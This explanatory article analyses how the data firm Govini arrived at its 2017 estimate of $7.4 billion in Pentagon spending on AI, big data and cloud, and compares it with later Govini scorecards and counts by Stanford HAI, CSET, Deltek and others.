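# Govini's estimates of Pentagon spending on artificial intelligence, big data and cloud

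## What Govini set out to measure, and from what records

In December 2017 the data-analytics firm Govini estimated that the US Department of Defense (DoD) had spent $7.4 billion on artificial intelligence, big data and cloud contracts in fiscal year (FY) 2017, which ended on 30 September. The figure comes from Govini's *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence, Big Data and Cloud Taxonomy*, which sorts six years of DoD contracts by technology and adds up the money in each group. Journalists, military officers and congressional researchers later quoted the total or parts of it.

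### The missing budget line

In April 2018, nobody could look up DoD's total AI spending in its budget, because the budget lists research money by "program element", a numbered line with a title and a sum, and AI didn't have one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), some AI money was in lines with general titles, and some was in the funding for larger systems that had an AI component. The Army, for example, had spread its FY2018 AI funding across Computer and Software Technology, Advanced Computer Science, and Ground Robotics. AI purchases also seldom produce items that can be counted, because the military either buys an algorithm and fits it into an existing system or buys a system that already contains one. People in the field had no agreed definition of AI, so careful analysts could draw the boundary in different places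 and get quite different totals. The Service suggested that Congress might create a program element for AI to make the spending easier to track.

Later budgets only partly identified AI spending. For FY2020, the Department of Defense (DoD) requested $208.8 million under a program element for its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, but that line covered a single office. Cornillie, in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, reported about $4 billion in planned DoD research on AI and machine learning for the same year, roughly nineteen times as much. Cornillie also wondered whether federal agencies were inflating their AI investments to improve their chances of getting funds. DoD gave a headline AI figure of $874 million in its FY2022 request, no dollar amount for FY2023, and $1.8 billion for FY2024, according to Fox News.

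Analysts can also measure spending from contract records. Whichever budget line the money came from, DoD usually spends it through a contract with a named seller, an amount and some description of the purchase, so analysts can group contracts by what DoD bought. Chris Taylor, then Govini's chief executive, argued for this approach in an August 2017 company press release, saying that "budget analyses are increasingly poor predictors of future activity."

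### Govini, Robert Work and the Third Offset

Eric Gillespie founded Govini in 2011. By 2017 it had offices in Arlington, Virginia, and San Francisco, and its venture investors included Accel Partners and Salesforce Ventures. Its customers were federal contractors, federal agencies, private equity firms and hedge funds. Most of them wanted to know where government money was going so they could sell to the government or invest in companies that did.

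Robert Work, who became Deputy Secretary of Defense in 2014, wrote in the foreword to the 2017 report that it was meant to help the Pentagon's new Under Secretary for Research and Engineering carry out the Third Offset Strategy. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel had announced this plan to keep a military edge through AI and autonomous systems in November 2014.

An "offset" here means using better technology to make up for an opponent's strength. By Work's account, the United States first offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies with battlefield nuclear weapons. These deterred less once the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity, so from the mid to late 1970s DoD turned to long-range sensors, guided weapons and the computer networks that joined them. The 1991 Gulf War showed how well the combination worked. By 2017 Russia and China were catching up in these technologies, and Work wanted AI in every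 part of the network: machines that learn from large data sets, software that helps people decide faster, and crewed and uncrewed systems that fight together.

Govini counted data technologies and cloud services as parts of the same effort as AI, because learning machines need big data and big data needs to be stored somewhere. The $7.4 billion figure therefore covers all three.

Work framed the exercise as a test of whether DoD was "putting its money where its mouth is". Govini concluded that it appeared to be, because spending on AI and autonomous systems had risen since FY2013, with a boost in FY2016 and FY2017, after Hagel's announcement. The timing fits, but the test is loose because Govini grouped contracts by technology, and a contract record rarely gives the strategic reason for a purchase. A supercomputer that a laboratory would have bought anyway counts the same as one bought because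 of the Third Offset. Work also told readers to take the report as a summation of spending rather than an argument about autonomous systems, but in its last pages Govini urges DoD to spend more on advanced computing and to keep investing in big data and cloud.

Work had ties to both the strategy and Govini, so he was not a detached judge of the question. The U.S. Naval Institute's biography, *The Honorable Robert O. Work*, credits him with significant work, alongside defense and intelligence leaders, to develop the strategy. Govini named him to its Board of Advisors on 9 August 2017, four months before the report came out, and Defense News' *Data analytics firm adds former DoD officials to advisory board* (2017) reported the appointment the next day. The foreword gives his former government title but not his advisory post. Corrin's *DoD spent $7.4 billion on big data, AI and the cloud* quoted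 him at length that December and did not mention the post either. Govini made him chairman of its board in June 2020, while he was also on the board of Raytheon Technologies, one of the largest defense contractors.

### What Govini had to sell

The report also serves as an advertisement for Govini. In the foreword, Work says Govini's tools track federal contract spending "down to the penny" and offers the new Under Secretary other ways of grouping the data on the company's Strategic Intelligence Platform. The opening pages list more than 60 contractors and universities, with stock symbols for the listed companies, and link to saved searches on Govini's own site. Much of the commentary is advice to sellers about which contractors lead each market and which stand to gain. The conclusion ends with a call for "hard, accurate decision-grade information", and the methodology note directly below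 it begins by describing such information as Govini's product.

DoD became a user of Govini's work and then a large customer. In 2018 Govini studied AI companies for Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan, according to Government Executive (2018). By 2020 the company said its platform was used across the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the military departments and the defense agencies. *Army Contracts Govini for $49M Ark AI Software-as-a-Service Agreement* (EnvZone, 2025) reports that in August 2025 the Army awarded the company a $49 million agreement for licenses to Ark, Govini's AI software for managing weapons programs and supply chains. Govini (2025) announced that it won a contract that October to supply Ark across the whole department. The company renamed itself Air in June 2026. *Air Wins DOW Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight* (Bennet, 2026) reports that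 it received a $31 million award in July for work on the supply chain for nuclear missiles.

The 2017 numbers may still be right. Govini has good reason to make them accurate, because its clients plan their business around its figures. But it also has reason to define a market broadly and present it as growing. Outsiders have little means of checking what it included, since Govini describes its insights as "only available through its Strategic Intelligence Platform".

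### Obligations, requests and potential value

Govini says in a one-paragraph methodology note that its reports sort federal "contract obligations and budgets" into segments. The 2017 report mostly uses the word "spending", but it ranks its segments by obligations, and the dollar figures are best read as obligations. An obligation is money the government has legally committed under a contract, whether or not it has paid yet.

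A hypothetical contract shows how much the figures that people call spending can differ. Suppose an Army laboratory wants software that picks out trucks in drone footage. The Army requests $3 million for the work under a general budget title such as computer technology, and Congress provides $2.5 million. The laboratory then signs a one-year contract for $2 million, with an option to extend it for four more years at $2 million a year. It obligates $2 million on signing and has paid the company $1.2 million by 30 September. The potential contract value, which is the total if the Army uses every option, is $10 million.

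Suppose the Army requests $3 million for a project, signs a contract worth up to $10 million, and obligates $2 million in the first year. A count like Govini's should record $2 million for that year. A count based on budget requests would show $3 million, if the researcher could find the project under its general title, and the winning company might well announce $10 million. If the Army drops the project after a year, it never obligates the other $8 million.

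Real contracts show the same gap. Govini itself won a place on a contract that Defense Daily's *Govini Nabs Spot On $919 Million Supply Chain Risk Awareness Contract* describes as potentially worth $919 million. That figure is a ceiling and gives little indication of what DoD would end up paying the company. Funding under the Army's $49 million agreement is to be settled order by order. The choice of measure can also greatly affect estimates of growth across many contracts. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in a study for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, found that the money DoD had committed to AI-related contracts roughly tripled in the year to August 2023, from $190 million to $557 million. TIME reported that the potential value of AI-related contracts across the federal government grew about thirteenfold over the same period, from $355 million to $4.6 billion, with DoD accounting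 for almost all of the increase.

Obligations are the soundest of these for Work's purpose, since they record what DoD committed to spend rather than what it hoped or was free to spend. They are uneven from year to year, though, because a large order is counted in the year it is signed even if the work takes longer. The totals are also less exact than the dollar amounts in the records, because someone has to decide which contracts are about AI. A contract for a radar with some machine learning in it poses the same problem as a budget line for the radar.

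Govini estimated its FY2017 figures from public data available through October 2017, about a month after the fiscal year ended. DoD contract actions normally appear in the public federal procurement database only after a 90-day delay. Govini does not name the database it used, but if it was this one, the records available at the end of October ran only to about the start of August. Govini would then have had to project spending for the last two months of the fiscal year, and the report gives no method for doing so.

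### What contract records leave out

The best-known gap in Govini's data is classified contracts. Work wrote that the data cover only unclassified contracts, "so this report tells only part of the story", but he still thought they were a clear indicator of how serious DoD was about the Third Offset. They are only if classified and unclassified spending move roughly together, which nobody can check from public records. If DoD moved a successful AI project from an unclassified contract to a classified one, Govini's count would fall even if the effort grew. The 2018 study for Shanahan also covered only unclassified contracts.

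Contract records cover only what the government pays to outsiders, so Govini's estimates also leave out the salaries of DoD's military and civilian staff who write software or analyze data, and the running costs of government laboratories. The Navy's research laboratories appear in the report as a main source of money for virtual agents (software that answers questions) because they pay others to do the work. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is a contractor and is on Govini's list. Two projects with the same aim and cost can therefore be treated differently, with one counted in full and the other left out, depending on who employs the researchers.

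The 2017 count may also leave out some outside spending, because its methodology doesn't mention research grants or "other transactions", which are agreements outside the standard federal procurement rules. Both have become common ways to pay for new technology. Tara Murphy Dougherty, a later chief executive of Govini, told Federal News Network that the company's 2022 count included both.

### Govini's counts of AI spending

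The study for Shanahan counted companies rather than dollars, so it is not in this list of Govini's publications on the subject.

- **December 2017:** the *Taxonomy* report, on DoD contracts from FY2012 to FY2017.
- **29 June 2022:** *The 2022 National Security Scorecard* (2022), on eleven technologies including AI, with spending across the whole federal government from FY2017 to FY2021.
- **17 July 2023:** *The 2023 National Security Scorecard* (2023), on twelve technologies, with AI again among them.
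- **June 2024:** *2024 National Security Scorecard* (2024), on fifteen technology areas, including how much AI funding was still going to research and development.
- **November 2025:** *2025 National Security Scorecard* (2025), the latest edition on the company's publications page as of September 2026. Govini's summary mentions spending trends but not AI, and Defense Daily's *DoD Materiel Readiness 'In Precarious Position,' Govini Scorecard Says* concentrates on shortages of weapons parts, so this edition may contain no AI count.

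## How the 2017 report arrived at $7.4 billion

Govini sorted unclassified DoD contracts into 25 technology groups, which it calls sub-segments, worked out how much DoD had obligated in each from FY2012 to FY2017, and added the groups together. The sub-segments belong to seven segments, and the segments belong to three categories: AI, big data and cloud. The addition is correct and anyone can check it, but the sorting matters more and is much harder to check.

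### Sorting the contracts

In the report, Govini defines each sub-segment in one line and links to a saved search on its platform. Machine learning, for example, is "the ability for computers to learn without being explicitly programmed". The search determines which contracts are counted, because a definition like that can't settle individual cases. Govini did not publish the search terms or say whether an analyst reviewed the results.

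The web addresses behind the links contain the names of the searches. If the 25 links are in the same order as the 25 labels, 23 of the names match, but "Deep Learning" appears to rest on a search called "Artificial Intelligence", and "Data Mining" on one called "Cluster Analysis". A search may have been changed without being renamed. But Govini's definition of deep learning, "mimicking cognitive functions such as learning or problem solving", also suggests a general AI search, because it would fit AI as a whole. The term normally means machine learning with many-layered neural networks. The $238.1 million labeled "Deep Learning" is therefore probably money for contracts that matched a general AI search, and a poor guide to what DoD spent on neural networks.

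Some of the contractors Govini names also suggest that its searches were broad. Intelligent Software Solutions leads the Machine Learning market because of WebTAS, a platform that Govini describes as integrating and visualizing data from several sources. BAE Systems ranks second in Intelligence Exploitation (turning raw intelligence into usable information), mostly for supporting an electronic-warfare system. Govini puts Raytheon's targeting systems in Computer Vision. All of these products may contain the technology they are listed under, but Govini gives no indication that it counted only the relevant part of each contract.

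A later project with Govini's data gives some idea of how much the total depends on the search method. *Tracking Industry in Government Contracts*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), searched a curated set of Govini's contract data for explicit mentions of AI or machine learning. It found 806 contracts across the federal government, worth $536 million since 2005. Over half of that money was in 2022, which leaves less than $268 million for all the other years. Govini's 2017 report gives $434 million for DoD in FY2017 in just two sub-segments, Machine Learning and Deep Learning.

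CSET warns that its figure is probably too low, because agencies often buy AI as one component of something else or describe it in other words. CSET's data set may also have been smaller than the one Govini used in 2017. Still, the gap between the two figures is so wide that Govini very likely searched for much more than the names of the technologies. A broad search finds AI that a literal search misses, but it also picks up contracts that have little to do with AI. Without the search terms, outsiders can't tell how much of Govini's total comes from each.

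### Adding up the segments

The table shows Govini's FY2017 figures and yearly growth rates, and the FY2012 column is calculated from them. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Category | Segment and its sub-segments | FY2017 | Growth a year | FY2012 (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | **Learning and Intelligence:** modeling and simulation 298.2; deep learning 238.1; machine learning 195.5; natural language processing 82.9; data mining 48.0 | 863 | 13.7% | 454 |
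| AI | **Advanced Computing:** supercomputing 258.4; neuromorphic engineering 97.8; quantum computing 68.8 | 425 | 11.6% | 245 |
| AI | **AI Systems:** virtual reality 557.5; computer vision 492.3; virtual agents 98.3 | 1,148 | 16.4% | 537 |
| Big data | **Analytics:** business analytics 914.0; intelligence exploitation 831.6; data analytics 493.3; data visualization software 183.2 | 2,422 | 0.5% | 2,362 |
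| Big data | **Data Collection and Processing:** data processing 243.6; data collection 238.5; data hygiene 151.5; data hygiene software 50.0 | 684 | 1.4% | 638 |
| Big data | **Big Data Technologies:** data warehouse 286.0; distributed processing software 71.3; data architecture and modeling 69.0 | 426 | 0.7% | 412 |
| Cloud | **Cloud Service Models:** infrastructure 779.1; platforms 347.7; software 280.8 | 1,408 | 8.9% | 919 |
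| | **Total** | **7,375** | **5.8%** | **5,567** |

Govini's total of $7,375 million consists of $2,436 million for AI, $3,532 million for big data and $1,408 million for cloud. Govini misprints the cloud figure as "$1.4 million" at one point, and Corrin repeated the error. About a third of the total is in three sub-segments (business analytics, intelligence exploitation and cloud infrastructure), none of which Govini files under AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions*, DoD obligated $320 billion on contracts in FY2017, so Govini's total was about 2.3 percent of DoD's contract spending.

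The total may count some money more than once. Govini's methodology note says that contracts with a broad scope "may be included under multiple categories". For example, the Army might sign a $10 million contract for software that finds vehicles in images and the rented servers it runs on. If Govini entered the full amount under both computer vision and cloud infrastructure, the contract would add $20 million to the total. The federal procurement database instead gives each contract a single product code, for whatever makes up most of the purchase, so an order for $1,000 of lumber and $500 of pipe is recorded as lumber. Govini's use of multiple categories allows it to include the smaller part of a purchase as well.

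Govini doesn't say whether it enters a contract's full amount each time or divides it, or how many contracts are affected. The 25 sub-segments add up to the reported total and reproduce the share Govini gives for each category (33, 47.9 and 19.1 percent), so Govini doesn't seem to have removed any overlap at the end.

Some overlap is likely. Under computer vision, Govini mentions research on neuromorphic chips (chips that imitate the wiring of the brain) for processing images, but neuromorphic engineering also has its own sub-segment. Leidos appears under computer vision for 3-D mapping work with the Army's Geospatial Center and under business analytics for a geospatial support program, though these may be separate contracts. As an illustration, if DoD's true spending were $6.7 billion and Govini counted a tenth of it twice, the total would be about $7.4 billion. The real overlap could be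 much smaller or larger.

### Growth since FY2012

Govini reports growth as a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly rate that would lead from the first figure to the last. From FY2012 to FY2017 there are five yearly steps, so the formula is:

CAGR = (FY2017 spending ÷ FY2012 spending)^(1/5) − 1

AI spending was $2,436 million in FY2017, after growing by 14.5 percent a year for five years. Dividing that figure by 1.145 to the fifth power, or 1.968, gives about $1.24 billion for FY2012. The same calculation gives $3.41 billion for big data and $0.92 billion for cloud. The total is $5.57 billion, close to the $5.6 billion that Govini reports for that year.

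Total spending therefore rose by about $1.8 billion. AI accounted for $1.2 billion of the increase, or two thirds, although it made up only a third of spending in FY2017. Cloud accounted for just over a quarter of the increase, and big data, the largest category, hardly grew.

Spending on computer vision grew by 19 percent a year between 2012 and 2017, more than doubling from about $206 million to $492 million. The yearly rate is easy to mistake for total growth, partly because Govini writes that computer vision "grew the most by 19 percent". Corrin reported this as growth of 19 percent over the whole period.

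Text copies of Govini's main chart also lack minus signs, so falling sub-segments look as if they grew. The data warehouse figure, 0.9 percent, is a decrease, as Govini says elsewhere in the report. Intelligence exploitation (7.5 percent) and data collection (5.4 percent) must be decreases too. If intelligence exploitation had risen by 7.5 percent a year, the Analytics segment would have grown by about 7 percent a year, but Govini gives 0.5 percent, which is consistent with a fall. Similarly, a rise in data collection would put its segment's growth at about 6 percent instead of the reported 1.4. Big data spending changed little overall because intelligence exploitation fell from about $1.23 billion to $832 million while business analytics rose from about $625 million to $914 million.

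A CAGR depends only on the first and last years, so one unusual year at the end can change it a great deal. Spending in the Advanced Computing segment fell from about $245 million in FY2012 to $228.5 million in FY2016, then jumped by 86 percent to $424.9 million in FY2017. That last year raised the segment's CAGR from about -2 percent to 11.6 percent. Data processing and data hygiene (cleaning errors out of data) were also lower in FY2016 than in FY2012, then rose by 87 and 54 percent, respectively, in FY2017.

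Nextgov's *Pentagon boosts emerging tech spend* mentions the jump in Advanced Computing alongside $300 million of computing procurements by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds much of DoD's early-stage research. DARPA may account for some of the jump, but Govini describes a spike in supercomputing, where the Army spent the most. Govini's figures imply that supercomputing contributed at least $107 million of the segment's $196 million rise. Buying a few large machines could explain that increase, and DoD would not need to buy them again the next year.

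FY2017 is also the year for which Govini had the least data. If it used the federal procurement database, it had to project August and September because *PGI 204.604 Responsibilities*, a DoD procurement rule, delays the data by 90 days.

Contract spending is heavy in those months because DoD hurries to commit money before it expires. The Congressional Research Service's *End-Year DOD Contract Spending* (2017) puts obligations at $26 billion in August 2016 and $43 billion in September, together 23 percent of the $298 billion for all of FY2016. FY2017 ended similarly, with a third of the year's contract money going out in the last quarter, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Races to Empty Its Coffers by Month’s End* (2018).

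If the contracts in Govini's count followed the seasonal pattern of FY2016, about $1.7 billion of the $7.4 billion was a projection, nearly as much as the entire rise since FY2012. The projection may have been good, since Govini had five earlier years of data on seasonal patterns. But one-off orders are hard to project. If the Army bought a supercomputer in the spring and Govini scaled up the year's spending so far, it would have counted part of the computer's price twice. Govini's figures for the earlier years are firmer, though corrections can change past years as well, according to the Federal Procurement Data System's *DoD Data Availability* notice.

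### What counts as AI

Virtual reality, at $557.5 million, is the largest sub-segment in Govini's AI category. Modeling and simulation is third, at $298.2 million, and supercomputing is fourth. Many people would not call any of these AI. Together with neuromorphic and quantum computing, they account for $1,281 million. Excluding all five leaves $1,155 million, a little under half of the category.

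Govini included them because DoD uses virtual reality mainly for battle simulation and training, and Govini argues that AI has a natural place there, having matched or beaten the best human thinkers in several settings. Some training systems of the time did use AI, such as those at a Navy facility in Hawaii, pictured with Corrin's article, where sailors train against artificially intelligent simulated forces.

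Govini defines the AI Systems segment as systems that make use of learning and intelligence technologies, so a simulator belongs in it only if it uses such technologies. But Govini also says the leading suppliers "are seeking to integrate AI with their solutions if they have not already", so at least some of the $557.5 million seems to have gone to simulators without AI.

The case for counting modeling and simulation as AI is weaker. Govini defines it as a way of understanding how a system behaves without testing it. Its examples include Northrop Grumman's models of missile threats for the Missile Defense Agency and the Navy's simulations of sensors. An engineer can build such a model from physics alone, without machine learning. This sub-segment makes up just over a third of the Learning and Intelligence segment, whose total others later quoted as DoD's spending on AI.

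Govini counts supercomputers and other advanced machines as AI spending because it considers computing power "the real enabler of AI". Machine learning does need a lot of computation, but supercomputers can be used for many other problems, and Govini doesn't say how much of the spending was for AI. DARPA paid for 68 percent of the quantum work, which Govini treats as an immature field. Neuromorphic chips are easier to justify as AI, since their designers copy the way neurons work. Govini also says AI depends on good data and cloud storage, yet it counts those in separate categories. Counting everything AI needs as AI spending would raise the AI figure to the full $7.4 billion, and under any narrower definition general-purpose computers should be excluded.

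DoD's own definition of AI came the year after the report, in its 2018 strategy. The strategy, as quoted in the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defines AI as machines' ability to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Computer vision, language processing and machine learning easily fit this definition, but a virtual-reality display or a fast computer doesn't without further software. Govini later moved closer to this definition. Its AI classification in Stanford HAI's *2023 AI Index Report* (2023) has no segment for virtual reality, simulation, supercomputing or quantum computing.

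The $1,155 million is also an imprecise count of AI spending. It still includes everything found by the searches for machine learning and computer vision, such as targeting sensors and data platforms, and it leaves out any simulators that did use AI. It is more useful for showing how much the definition matters. The narrower definition halves the total but barely changes the trend, since the six remaining sub-segments grew by about 16 percent a year, slightly faster than the AI category as a whole.

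### Whether DoD was funding its strategy

Govini called the record "a glass half full" and concluded that DoD appeared to be paying for the Third Offset. The growth in AI is fairly good evidence for this, because it holds under a narrow definition and because DoD's contracting as a whole was not growing nearly as fast. The Congressional Research Service found that DoD's contract obligations fell by an average of 6.5 percent a year between FY2008 and FY2015, after inflation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, reported in *Acquisition Trends 2018* that they then rose by 8 percent in FY2016 and 5 percent in FY2017. AI's share of the contract budget therefore almost certainly went up.

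It is less clear that the strategy caused the increase. The Third Offset began in early FY2015, so a growth rate measured from FY2012 includes more than two years before the strategy existed. The changes after it began are better evidence. Govini reports a rapid rise in Learning and Intelligence in FY2016, and cloud spending rose 31 percent that year, far more than contract spending overall. But Govini says AI was only one of several reasons for the move to the cloud, and the largest jump of FY2017, in Advanced Computing, is based partly on a projection.

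Govini also words its conclusion more broadly than its data support. It refers to spending on "AI and autonomous systems", and Work's foreword lists uncrewed systems and robotics among the technologies DoD needed to develop. However, none of the 25 sub-segments is for drones, robots or uncrewed vehicles. Govini counted much of the software and computing behind such machines, but it did not separately count DoD's spending on the machines themselves.

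## How later Govini counts and other estimates compare

Govini's later counts of AI spending are much lower than its first, although they cover more of the government. Its 2017 report put DoD's AI contracts at $2.4 billion in FY2017. About five years later, Govini put AI spending by the entire federal government in FY2017 at $1.3 billion.

### Govini's figures in Stanford's AI Index

The lower figure comes from the *AI Index Report 2023* (2023), part of a yearly statistical review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and uses spending data from Govini. The total rises every year, from $1.29 billion in FY2017 to $2.70 billion in FY2021 and $3.28 billion in FY2022. The largest segments in FY2022 were decision science ($1.19 billion) and computer vision ($0.82 billion). These totals include research grants and other transactions as well as contracts, so their broader coverage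 alone should put them well above the totals in the 2017 report.

The later figures are lower partly because Govini had stopped counting virtual reality, simulation, supercomputers and quantum computers as AI. But segments that kept their names shrank too. The 2017 report has DoD spending $492 million on computer vision in FY2017, while the later series has the whole government spending $430 million. The 2017 report put DoD spending on machine learning and deep learning at $434 million, while the later series put machine learning at $210 million for all agencies. Govini may have moved some of that spending to decision science, a segment the 2017 report did not have.

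A change in method probably explains much of the rest. In 2017 Govini could enter one contract under several categories. For the later series it made the segments mutually exclusive, which should prevent double counting. According to the appendix, Govini starts with a list of search terms, removes those that bring in the wrong contracts, and searches again. It sorts the records with language-processing software and supervised machine learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labeled. Company experts then review the structure of the classification, which is not the same as checking individual contracts. This process is more careful than anything Govini described in 2017, but the appendix gives neither the search terms nor an error rate.

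Govini revised the series a year later. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives revised totals from $1.38 billion in FY2018 to $3.33 billion in FY2023, and a footnote mentions "minor adjustments" to the classification. The totals moved by 12 percent at most, but the segments changed more. The table shows both versions of the FY2022 figures, in billions of dollars.

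| Segment | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Decision science | 1.19 | none |
| Computer vision | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Autonomy | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| Machine learning | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Natural language processing | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| **Total** | **3.28** | **3.19** |

The four remaining segments gained a combined $1.10 billion, nearly all of what decision science had held, so Govini seems to have moved those contracts rather than dropped them. Its figure for machine learning spending in FY2022 more than doubled, although the government's actual spending had not changed. The 2024 edition also shows autonomy spending falling by 56 percent in FY2023 while machine learning spending rose by 72 percent, and some of that shift may also come from reclassified contracts.

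Neither edition gives DoD's share of Govini's totals. FedScoop's *Federal gov spending on AI hit $3.3B in fiscal 2022* attributed much of that year's increase to the Pentagon, on the grounds that AI research budgets at "nondefense" agencies had slipped to $1.7 billion. Those budgets are a separate series from Govini's. The "nondefense" label, which FedScoop took from the 2023 edition, also looks like a mistake, because Stanford HAI breaks the research budgets down by agency in the 2024 edition, and DARPA and the rest of DoD make up more than a third of the FY2023 total.

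### What replaced Govini's data

Stanford HAI used Govini's data in the 2023 and 2024 editions of its AI Index report, then began making its own estimates. For the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), it ran language-processing software over public contract and grant records and found $831 million in federal AI contracts in 2023 and $4.5 billion in grants. DoD accounted for 75 percent of the contract money, or about $620 million. That is close to the $557 million that Larson and colleagues found DoD had committed in the year to August 2023.

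For Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the researchers began counting only money that an agency obligates after AI first appears in an award. If an agency signed a ten-year software contract in 2015 and added an AI task in 2021, the money it obligated from 2015 to 2020 would no longer count. The reported total for 2013 to 2023 fell from $19.7 billion in the earlier edition to $10.8 billion for grants, and from $5.2 billion to $3.2 billion for contracts. The new rule is the most likely reason.

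The 2026 edition's running totals imply that the whole government spent about $270 million on AI in 2017, grants included. Govini's revised method gives nearly five times as much for that year, and the 2017 report gives nine times as much for DoD's contracts alone. The Stanford count may well be too low, since an agency can buy AI without saying so in the record, but the 2017 report's figure is at the high end of the range.

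The newer data also allow a rough guess at how much of the spending in Govini's series was DoD's. In 2024, DoD provided 74 percent of federal AI money awarded through contracts and other transactions, but only 2 percent of the money awarded through grants. Grants made up nearly half of Govini's FY2023 total. If DoD's shares were similar in Govini's data, it spent about $1.3 billion on AI in FY2023, a little over half of what Govini reported for FY2017.

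### The National Security Scorecards

The Stanford figures use a classification that Govini built for its annual scorecards. The scorecards cover very different subjects, and not all of them count contracts. Govini's *2021 Federal Scorecard* (2021), for example, sorts DoD's FY2022 budget request by "elements of warfare".

According to Breaking Defense's *The US isn’t investing nearly enough in critical tech to outpace China*, the 2022 edition puts federal spending on AI, machine learning and autonomy at $12 billion in FY2021. The AI Index, also using Govini's figures, gives $2.7 billion for the same year. The difference probably comes from a segment called "data-at-scale", which covers storing, acquiring and combining data. Stanford HAI lists it in the appendix as one of Govini's six AI segments, but the chart shows only the other five. If the totals for those five are the same in both publications,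 data-at-scale accounts for about $9.3 billion of the $12 billion. The 2017 report would have put most of that under big data.

The 2022 scorecard's main finding was that federal spending on critical technologies nearly doubled, from $60.7 billion in FY2017 to $117.2 billion in FY2021. Govini started from a DoD list of 14 such technologies, but its own classification has 11. AI contributed little to the increase. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, civilian agencies spent nearly $40 billion on biotechnology in FY2021 and the Army more than $20 billion, together about half of the year's total.

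Govini also said that US spending on AI and other critical technologies was low compared with that of competitors in China. Its evidence was weak. Tara Murphy Dougherty, its chief executive, acknowledged in C4ISRNET's *US must invest in emerging tech to keep pace with China* (2022) that some of the Chinese figures covered the whole economy while the American ones covered only the government, which she called "a bit of an apples to oranges situation".

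In 2023, Govini announced that its new scorecard "indicates China is winning the AI race". Federal contracts are a small part of any such race. Private AI investment in 2022 was $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by MeriTalk. Govini could still be right that the United States is slow to put new software and hardware into its weapons, a narrower complaint in the same scorecard that Breaking Defense quoted. But a spending total can't show that either, because it doesn't record what the military did with its purchases.

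In 2024 Govini divided government spending on AI into 12 subcategories and found that in nine of them, more than 65 percent of the money was still going to research and development. Govini (2024) presented this as an overreliance on research at the expense of AI that is ready for use. The finding is plausible. Deltek, a company that sells research on federal contracting, also found that most AI contract money went to research, and ExecutiveGov's *Federal Agencies Spent $7.7B on AI in Past 3 Fiscal Years* gives Deltek's figure as 60 percent for FY2020 to FY2022.

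However, the research share could be high even if the military is using plenty of AI. Research contracts tend to name the technology they are for, while AI inside a finished radar or aircraft may never appear in the contract description. If Govini included grants, as it did in the data for Stanford, that would also raise the share. And nine of 12 subcategories could account for a small part of the money. Govini also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells software to speed up weapons purchases.

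### CSET's search of Govini's data

CSET's project comes closest to an outside test of Govini's data, though CSET called it exploratory and used a curated set of contracts. CSET counted $536 million since 2005 in contracts that named AI or machine learning. Govini counted $2.05 billion in AI contracts for FY2022 alone, nearly four times as much.

Most of that gap probably comes from contracts that involve AI but don't mention it. CSET found 827 contracts that mention Microsoft Azure, a cloud service with machine-learning tools, compared with 806 that mention AI or machine learning. An agency might buy Azure for those tools or just to store files, and the contract title often doesn't show which.

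Some contracts also have no dollar amount. CSET looked at 54 contracts with DataRobot, an AI software company, and found that DoD had signed twice as many as the Department of Homeland Security, but Homeland Security's recorded spending was seven times as high. DoD's contracts were more likely to lack a payment figure, so the records may understate its spending. A few large awards also have a large effect on the total in a data set this small. Four contracts with one supplier, ECS Federal, make up about 15 percent of the $536 million.

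### Rival counts

Other organizations have counted AI spending in different ways. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) used separate counts of federal contracts and DoD's research budget from Bloomberg Government, a subscription research service. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) covers contract obligations. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) adds up potential contract values, and IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* (2026) gives DoD's part of that analysis.

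| Source | What is counted | Whose money | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govini, 2017 report | AI contracts, including simulators and supercomputers | DoD | FY2017 | $2.4 billion |
| Govini, in Stanford HAI's 2023 edition | AI contracts, grants and other transactions | All agencies | FY2022 | $3.3 billion |
| Govini's 2022 scorecard, in Breaking Defense | AI and autonomy, with data-at-scale | All agencies | FY2021 | $12 billion |
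| CSET | Contracts that name AI or machine learning | All agencies | 2005 to early 2023 | $536 million |
| Bloomberg Government, in Stanford HAI's 2022 edition | Contracts with AI keywords | All agencies; DoD | FY2021 | $1.79 billion; $1.14 billion |
| Deltek | AI contract obligations | All agencies | FY2022 to FY2024 | $5.6 billion |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | Obligations under contracts and other transactions, once AI appears | All agencies; DoD | 2024 | $810 million; about $600 million |
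| Bloomberg Government, in Stanford HAI's 2022 edition | Whole research programs with AI keywords | DoD | FY2022 request | $10.0 billion |
| DoD, in Stanford HAI's 2024 edition | Unclassified research specific to AI | DoD | FY2022 request; FY2024 request | $0.87 billion; $1.8 billion |
| IBM, on the Brookings analysis | Potential value of AI contracts | DoD | 2026 | $90.7 billion |

The commercial counts are close once grants and other transactions, the main reason Govini's totals are higher, are excluded. Govini then has $2.05 billion in contracts for FY2022 and $1.68 billion for FY2023, an average of just under $1.9 billion. Deltek's $5.6 billion over three years averages the same per year. Bloomberg Government has $1.79 billion for FY2021, when Govini's contracts came to roughly $1.7 billion. The three firms aren't fully independent checks on each other, since they all search federal award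 records and may use similar keywords. Still, their counts make the 2017 report look even more unusual, because its AI figure for DoD in FY2017 is higher than any of these yearly contract totals for the entire government several years later.

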